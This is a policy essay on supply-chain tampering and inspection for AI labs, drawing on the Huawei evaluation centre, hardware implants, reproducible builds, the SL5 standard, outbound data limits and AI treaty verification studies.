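The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), its report for 2016–17, concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". A year later, the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered "only limited assurance", mainly because nobody could trace the code from the centre to the networks and because Huawei relied on outside software whose makers would soon stop supporting it.

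The 2017 conclusion was more reassuring than the later ones, but it predated delivery of the full code and so rested on weaker evidence. The centre's staff had since looked more closely and learned how much they did not know. They were as competent as before, and the board praised them every year.

In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and no material progress since the previous year. In 2020 it found limited progress and kept its assurance at the same level, but said this did not mean British networks were more vulnerable than before. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the last the board is known to have published, recorded good progress on particular problems. Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported during 2020 and promised binary equivalence for all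 network products sold to Britain from December 2020. But the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of the software. It expected better assurance in future, mainly because of a new law on telecoms security.

### Poor engineering and back doors

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018. Many were elementary, such as default passwords and weak encryption. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. Huawei had cut this to six copies in a later version, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

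None of the published reports claims that the centre found a Chinese back door. In both 2019 and 2020, the NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects the centre had found, which many kinds of attacker could exploit. That judgement covers only those defects, and the NCSC did not say there were no others.

It can be hard to tell poor engineering from sabotage. After the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment in 2019, the company's repair added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. A suspicious inspector could call this a back door, but the NCSC attributed it to poor repair processes and a lack of security awareness. Some of Huawei's programmers had also given unsafe functions the names of safe ones, and the NCSC thought they might be hiding bad practice from reviewers. Both explanations are plausible, given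 how much other careless work the centre found. But a saboteur could hide one deliberate flaw among several hundred accidental ones, and an inspector who found it would probably report it as another mistake.

### Huawei's reply and Britain's decision

Huawei had rejected a 2016 report in which the centre described many of the same problems. After the NCSC pressed it again in late 2018, the company accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The board called this no more than a proposed budget for unspecified activities. In response to the 2019 report, a senior Huawei executive told the South China Morning Post that the company had opened its source code to testing and hoped that other suppliers would do the same. The defects became public because Huawei allowed an inspection that its competitors did not undergo, so the reports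 cannot show whether its software was worse than theirs.

In January 2020 Britain decided that telephone companies could keep using Huawei equipment under restrictions, and the centre's work was one of the conditions. The NCSC described the centre as a fundamental part of its arrangements with Huawei. In July the government told telephone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by 2027. According to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*, the government expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay Britain's 5G network by up to two years. It did not plan to remove Huawei equipment from older mobile networks or from broadband.

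The centre had not found a back door in the meantime. After the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei in May 2020, the NCSC feared that it could no longer give sufficient assurance about some products. Huawei had already begun replacing American components, and the centre expected to need much more hardware analysis to be as confident in the new versions. After ten years of study, it knew a great deal about particular products but much less about what Huawei would build once its suppliers changed.

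Huawei's spokesman Ed Brewster told Telecoms Tech News that the decision was "about US trade policy and not security". American policy did prompt the change, but it also affected security by weakening the inspection on which Britain had relied.

The public record then stops. According to City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, the then culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, reportedly decided to shelve the next report, although the centre kept working. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since replaced the oversight board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements". Outsiders therefore can't check whether Huawei kept its promise on binary equivalence.

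### What the searches needed

The NSA could remove the embassy's equipment because the United States owned it and could replace most of it within a few months. An AI lab could probably spare a few servers, but not a whole data centre. The British centre relied on long-term access instead, and needed about 40 vetted specialists to study one company's products. At that rate, covering ten of an AI lab's suppliers would take about 400 people. The oversight board had already found that the pool of suitable recruits was small.

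The two searches needed different amounts of help from the supplier. The NSA needed little from IBM beyond unaltered typewriters, because someone else had tampered with the suspect machines after they left the factory. The British centre was meant to deal with a supplier that might itself be the threat, so it needed Huawei's code, tools and hardware. Huawei had a strong reason to provide them because it wanted to sell to Britain, but its cooperation was uneven. In 2020 it delivered hardware late for six of nine requests, and a contractual dispute limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. Labs and governments have less power over NVIDIA than Britain had over Huawei, because NVIDIA has few rivals.

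Inspectors learned a lot from a short visit to the supplier when they could choose what to examine. In June 2018 the oversight board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai, where the company presented its process for managing outside software. The NCSC then picked one component, OpenSSL, and asked to see its records in the live development database. It found that Huawei's products could use an unmanageable number of versions, including some with known vulnerabilities. The NCSC could not have learned this at a British telephone company, and it might not have learned it in Shanghai if Huawei had chosen the example.

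The Moscow search succeeded mainly because the NSA had a specific suspicion. In 1983 it learned that Soviet agents were putting implants in embassy office equipment, and its staff searched until they found one. The technician who examined typewriters in 1978 had only a guess about where to look. The British centre suspected a supplier in general terms, which led it to many flaws but gave it no way to identify a deliberate one. Even buyers who know they are a target can miss tampering if they don't know what form it will take. In September 2024 thousands of pagers that the armed group Hezbollah had bought exploded in Lebanon. According to news reports, the group had checked them on delivery and found nothing.

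The field inspectors who found the last ten altered typewriters needed less skill than the NSA's team, which had already shown them what the alteration looked like. Inspectors at an AI lab could work the same way if a specialist laboratory had first found an implant in the same kind of server. To find an altered chip, the laboratory would have to compare a chip with its design file, which only the supplier can provide.

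## Designs for checks that reach beyond the site

Inspectors at an AI lab would learn more if they could combine what they find on site with evidence from the lab's suppliers. Engineers have proposed several ways to get this evidence or do without it. The table shows which kinds of tampering each could expose.

| Remedy | Insider changes the source code or chip design | Tampering during the build or at the factory | Alteration in transit |
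|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | No | Yes for software, no for chips | Yes for software, no for hardware |
| Supplier audits | Sometimes | Only if auditors tie the finished product to what they reviewed | No |
| Diverse suppliers | Exposes nothing, but may block the attack | Same | Same |
| Sealed custody | No | No | Yes, if nobody can copy the seal |
| Remote attestation | No | Only if it came after the maker recorded the correct firmware | Altered firmware, but not added parts |

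### Rebuilding software from its source code

With Orion's source code and a reproducible build, SolarWinds' customers could have detected SUNBURST by compiling the program themselves and comparing the result with the version SolarWinds shipped. One rebuild can also serve many users. For example, a university could compile a release of PyTorch and publish the fingerprint for every lab that uses it.

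The result of a rebuild depends on which source files it starts from. A necessary part of the XZ Utils back door was only in the packaged releases, so compiling the code in the public repository would have produced a different program from the official one, while starting from the release package would have reproduced the back door exactly.

Even after a match, the lab still has to trust the source code and the compiler. The check also requires publishers to make their builds repeatable, which Huawei struggled for years to do. Some publishers instead offer a signed record of how they built a program. RAND, a US research organisation, recommends in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that labs facing capable states use only software with such records, under a scheme called SLSA. But it warns that SLSA covers the build and not the source code, so a publisher could certify malicious code that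 it wrote itself. A certified program may also depend on uncertified ones. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms could pass a strict review, because they depend on so many other packages.

An attacker could still send a compromised update to one lab and the clean version to everyone else. Publishers can make this harder by listing the fingerprint of every release in a public log whose entries nobody can change, and labs can refuse any update not listed there. An attacker who controlled the publisher's systems could add the extra version to the log, but outsiders would then see that it existed.

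Nothing similar is practical for chips. A customer with the full design of an accelerator would need a second advanced factory to make a copy, and even chips from two honest factories would differ slightly.

### Auditing the supplier

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs an audit programme called S.A.F.E. A hardware maker hires a security firm from an approved list to review a product's firmware. The firm publishes a short report with a hash of the version it reviewed, which customers can compare with the hash of the firmware on their own machines.

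Inspectors at a lab could also use these reports to check whether a server's BMC firmware matches a copy that an outside auditor has reviewed, which is better evidence than a match with the maker's own copy. They would still rely on the auditor to recognise a deliberate flaw, and the maker chooses and pays the auditor. Each update needs a new review, so a lab may have to choose between the audited version and the latest one. A firmware review also would not detect a circuit added at the factory.

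RAND recommends that labs defending against capable states use only hardware with audited source code. It describes network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap.

Audits are weakest when the supplier is the attacker. One of RAND's examples is Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades. Any auditor the company hired would have been working for its hidden owners. A government that inspected its own embassy's locks and staff would have found nothing wrong, because it had bought the compromised machine in the ordinary way.

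### Buying from two suppliers

Using two suppliers can keep one compromised product from being enough for an attack to succeed, though it doesn't detect tampering. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires labs to encrypt traffic between their sites with at least two devices in series, from different manufacturers. If each device independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 1%.

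This works because the data has to pass through both devices. A lab that runs the same model on two makers' accelerators increases its risk, because each maker's chips hold the weights and a thief needs to compromise only one make. With the same figures, the chance that at least one make is compromised is 19%, nearly twice the risk with a single supplier.

The two suppliers may also share subcontractors. Many competing chip designers use TSMC's factories, for example, and American Megatrends' BMC firmware is common in data centres. If there is a 5% chance that a shared subcontractor has compromised both encryption devices, the chance that both are compromised rises from 1% to about 6%. Thiergart and colleagues ask for diverse suppliers only where feasible, and for other precautions where the market is too small.

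Inspectors compare answers against those from a trusted copy of the model, and running that copy on a second make of accelerator could be useful. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, though, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference between answers was suspicious.

### Sealed custody and remote attestation

Sealed custody defends against interdiction, which the NSA used to install some of the tools in its ANT catalog. Somebody the lab trusts seals the equipment at the factory and records what the seal looks like, and the lab checks the seal against that record on arrival. A trusted courier can also travel with the shipment.

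The lab then has to trust that nobody can copy the seal. The NSA has taken documents about a shipment's packing from computers it had already entered, so a lab should keep its seal records off the supplier's network. Customs officers may also lawfully open a box. The lab would know from the broken seal that somebody had opened it but not what they had done, so it would have to reject the server or send it for examination. Sealing a finished server can't protect the processors, memory and circuit boards on their earlier journeys to the assembly plant.

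With remote attestation, a checker can test a whole fleet from another country. A typical accelerator contains a secret key that its maker installed during manufacture. When the accelerator starts, it measures its firmware, much as a server does in measured boot. The checker sends a random number, and the accelerator signs this number together with the measurements, which prevents the accelerator from reusing an old answer. The checker then verifies the signature with the maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the maker's list of expected values.

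Attestation should expose firmware that somebody altered after the maker compiled its list of expected measurements. The checker still trusts the maker for the key, the list and the circuit that takes the measurements. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can undermine its attestation. A lab that rents its servers therefore trusts the cloud company's staff as well as the chip maker.

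### The SL5 Standard

SL5 is short for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024 by the attackers that each should withstand. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. One category is supply-chain attacks, which RAND divides into three kinds:

- attacks through services and equipment that the lab uses
- attacks through outside code that it builds into its own
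- attacks through vendors with access to its information

Supplier tampering also appears elsewhere in the list, such as deliberate back doors in products that control access. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks are. Many of those with national-security experience said the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about. This is hearsay, but it supports the suspicion that published cases are a small share of the total. RAND concluded that no lab could reach the fifth level in 2024, and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

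The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working with AI labs, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The lead author is Lisa Thiergart, who wrote one of the treaty studies with Aaron Scher. The standard assumes attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. This draft focuses on measures that labs must begin years ahead to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

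Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, a lab should test a sample. The tests check that the server's main processor can't read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation produces valid signatures, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They show whether these security features work but don't search for hidden circuits, so a hardware Trojan that waits for a trigger would pass all three.

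The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. X-rays could reveal an added component, as they did with the typewriters from Moscow, but ordinary X-ray equipment can't show the individual transistors of a modern chip. Images taken at delivery would still be a useful reference for that particular server, because inspectors could X-ray it again two years later and look for differences without asking the supplier for anything.

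Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a sample size, although a small sample would probably miss a few altered accelerators in a large fleet.

Thiergart and colleagues warn in their draft that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can install a back door that will "bypass all other security mechanisms". They ask chip makers to protect against tampering throughout design, manufacture and assembly, and tell labs to negotiate security features before the design is final. A lab can put these requirements in a contract but can't easily check that the maker has complied. The draft also calls for accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. That would stop an intruder at the lab from installing altered firmware, but it would make the lab more dependent on the maker's signing key, and SUNBURST carried a valid SolarWinds signature.

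Other controls in the draft deal with suppliers. Labs should keep an inventory of their suppliers, assess them continuously, screen people with access to hardware development, and make sure that security terms in contracts also bind subcontractors. For most of these controls, the draft adds a sentence or two and refers readers to an existing NIST guide. The controls would make tampering harder, but they give an inspector little to measure.

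### Limiting what can leave the lab

An implant that steals model weights has to get them out of the building, so a lab can try to block the theft without finding the implant. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes this argument. Weights are very large compared with most secrets, so a lab might limit the total data leaving its servers tightly enough that even an attacker who fully controls the servers could not send out the weights, while customers could still use the model.

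The time needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Sending one terabyte takes about 32 years at one kilobyte per second, but under 12 days at one megabyte per second.

RAND suggests limiting the total data that leaves over all connections each year to a share of the size of the weights, such as 5%. Hardware would enforce the limit, for example through cables that can't carry more. But the limit must leave room for the text that paying customers receive, and *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day. The paper proposes compressing this text. If compression shrank it to a tenth of its size, the lab could set the limit ten times lower.

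| Outbound limit | Equivalent rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte per second | 1 kilobyte per second | about 32 years |
| 5% of one terabyte a year | about 1.6 kilobytes per second | 20 years |
| 1 megabyte per second | 1 megabyte per second | under 12 days |
| 100 gigabytes a day | about 1.2 megabytes per second | 10 days |
| 1 terabyte a day | about 12 megabytes per second | 1 day |

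One kilobyte per second is roughly 170 words of English per second, enough for about 40 people reading without a break. A limit that low might suit a research group using an unreleased model, but not a popular product. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures include outbound limits, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

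Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in an isolated network inside a single building and limit how much data can leave it. Anything larger would have to travel on encrypted drives. They have not yet decided what the limit should be.

This approach suits inherited compromise because the lab doesn't need to know which component is compromised. It has to trust only the few devices that enforce the limit, not every chip and program behind them. An ordinary inspection could check the limit by tracing every cable that leaves the building and trying to send more data than the limit allows. Inspectors would also have to look for other ways out, such as a radio link like IRONCHEF's. Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded rooms without wireless devices, and for metal racks that cut radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. Data could also be carried out, since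 a terabyte fits on a small drive and a broken server going back to the supplier may contain drives.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. An attacker could compress the weights before sending them. If storing each weight less precisely cut their size to a quarter, the 32 years would become eight. RAND also lets a lab keep copies of the weights at several protected sites, each with its own limit. If 20 sites could each send out 5% of the weights a year, an implant at all of them could send a different 5% from each and finish within a year. Breaking into every site separately would be difficult, but a supplier's compromised update might reach all 20 at once. The lab would do better to set one limit for all copies together.

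A limit on outbound data does nothing against sabotage. Eclypsium's demonstrations altered a model's answers without sending anything out, and a hidden function that shut down the accelerators wouldn't need to either. The limit also can't protect small secrets. At one kilobyte per second, a 32-byte encryption key leaves in about a thirtieth of a second, and 100 kilobytes of source code in under two minutes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that no single person or system has all of it, which would also reduce what one compromised machine could reveal.

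### When the inspector comes from a rival state

Under an agreement between rival states, the inspectors may have reasons not to find an implant. American inspectors visiting a Chinese lab that used NVIDIA accelerators would come from the supplier's home state. They would also come from the state that planted the implant if a US agency had altered the lab's servers in transit. An inspector who knew about an implant and kept quiet would have a detection rate of zero, so a clean report would leave the estimated chance of compromise unchanged. The visit might even help the inspectors' government by showing it which equipment the lab buys and how the lab checks deliveries.

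A team from several states would be more credible, since members from one state would have reason to report an implant placed by another. The lab's own staff have the strongest motive to search, because they are the victims. That is unusual in arms control, where the host normally has something to hide. But the lab might not want to admit what it found, and the other state would have to trust its report.

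The inspectors' instruments also come through a supply chain, so a lab has good reason to keep a rival state's electronics away from its servers. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. If the lab provides the instruments instead, the inspectors can't trust the readings.

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with this problem for decades. Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019) describes a visit by Russian inspectors to the United States in the early 2000s. Their hosts would not let them examine secret weapon components directly, and instead showed them a green light on a radiation detector as proof that the components were real. One of the Russians said the light proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. Alexander Glaser, a professor at Princeton, said that someone who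 owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the setting "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that after thirty years of research no system had satisfied both the host and the inspector. The host has to be sure that the detector won't leak the warhead's design, and the inspector has to be sure that it contains no hidden switch that lets the host choose the result.

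Their own detector uses an Apple IIe home computer with a 6502 processor, a 1970s chip with only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in today's processors. Hobbyists and researchers have photographed the 6502 and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so both sides can know what it should look like. The chip is also too weak to hide much extra activity, and whoever made a chip forty years ago could hardly have planned a back door for an inspection device that nobody had yet designed.

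The detector compares a warhead's gamma radiation with a template, a measurement from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then calculates

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

where *M*ᵢ is the number of rays in group *i* for the item under inspection, *T*ᵢ is the number in the template, and Σ means adding up the results for all 12 groups. A small total means that the two match. The light turns green if the total is below a threshold that the two states have agreed, and the inspector never sees the measurements.

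Kütt and Glaser tested it with small laboratory radiation sources instead of warheads. They measured the reference source 150 times, and then 150 times with a weak second source added. The totals were clearly different. The program is about 4,000 bytes, so an inspector could realistically read all of it. The designs are public.

The device still requires trust in some of its parts. Companies still make the 6502, so a host could substitute a modified modern copy. Kütt and Glaser plan to check chips against the known design with X-ray microscopes, or to confirm their age. The device also contains a commercial power supply and a separate chip that turns the detector's signal into numbers, and neither has been examined as closely as the processor. Kütt and Glaser note that ordinary parts could replace the power supply.

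States could also use random selection. Suppose the host built ten identical detectors, and the inspectors picked one at random to use and took the other nine home to dismantle. If the host had altered one detector, there would be a 10% chance that the inspectors used it. If the host had altered two or more, the inspectors would take at least one of them home, and could find the change if they knew what the chips should look like. That is a reasonable condition for a processor as simple as the 6502.

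Old processors would be of limited use at an AI lab. A processor running at one megahertz that needed four steps to read each byte would take about 46 days just to read one terabyte of weights. Inspectors might use a simple device like this to check a small firmware image or to count the data passing through a cable. The accelerators would still be too complicated for anyone to rebuild by hand.

### What the AI treaty studies cover

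Three studies of how states could verify an AI agreement touch on back doors in chips, but they focus on how chips are used rather than on whether someone has breached a lab.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers back doors in the most detail. Drawing on 18 expert interviews and published work, Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check what states do with thousands of AI chips over several months: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They recognise that the chips' own security features are only as trustworthy as their suppliers, and say that insecure chips may have to be replaced. They also outline options for detecting hardware back doors at scale. Their list of research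 problems includes checking whether a scan of a finished chip matches its design, which the Bochum researchers attempted on much smaller chips.

Baker and colleagues' alternative is to leave the chips alone and attach separate monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. Inspectors then don't have to trust the accelerators, but somebody has to make, deliver and check the devices. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip features and the external devices until research has advanced substantially. Whistleblowers and interviews need less preparation, but they would reveal little about a supplier's implant if investigators spoke only to the lab's staff, who probably wouldn't know about it. A programme that also protected engineers at chip and firmware companies would have a better chance.

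Scher and Thiergart consider how states could locate AI chips, confirm that nobody is using them for a large training run, and check the results of tests on models. They treat tampering mainly as a way to defeat these checks. For example, a chip could report its location with a signature from a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Their proposals for securing the chip supply chain aim to prevent smuggling and ensure that new chips contain the right monitoring functions and resist tampering. They also argue that states can often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. That is sensible for counting chips, but more access to a data centre would not help inspectors find a circuit added at the factory.

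The third study, which researchers at MIRI published in November 2025, is a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It would restrict large training runs and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Its checks for tampering are also aimed mainly at the host state.

The checks in these studies are designed to catch a cheating host, so they could miss an inherited compromise, in which the host is the victim. A lab could pass every check in such a treaty, with all its chips present and every training run declared, while an implant from a supplier copied its weights.

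Limits on data flow could serve both purposes. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions but could not usefully join a larger training run. MIRI points out that such limits depend only on the amount and rate of communication, whereas network taps usually read the content. Rival inspectors could therefore measure the flow without seeing the weights. The two purposes need different limits, however, because a connection too slow for training might still let a terabyte of weights out in a few days.
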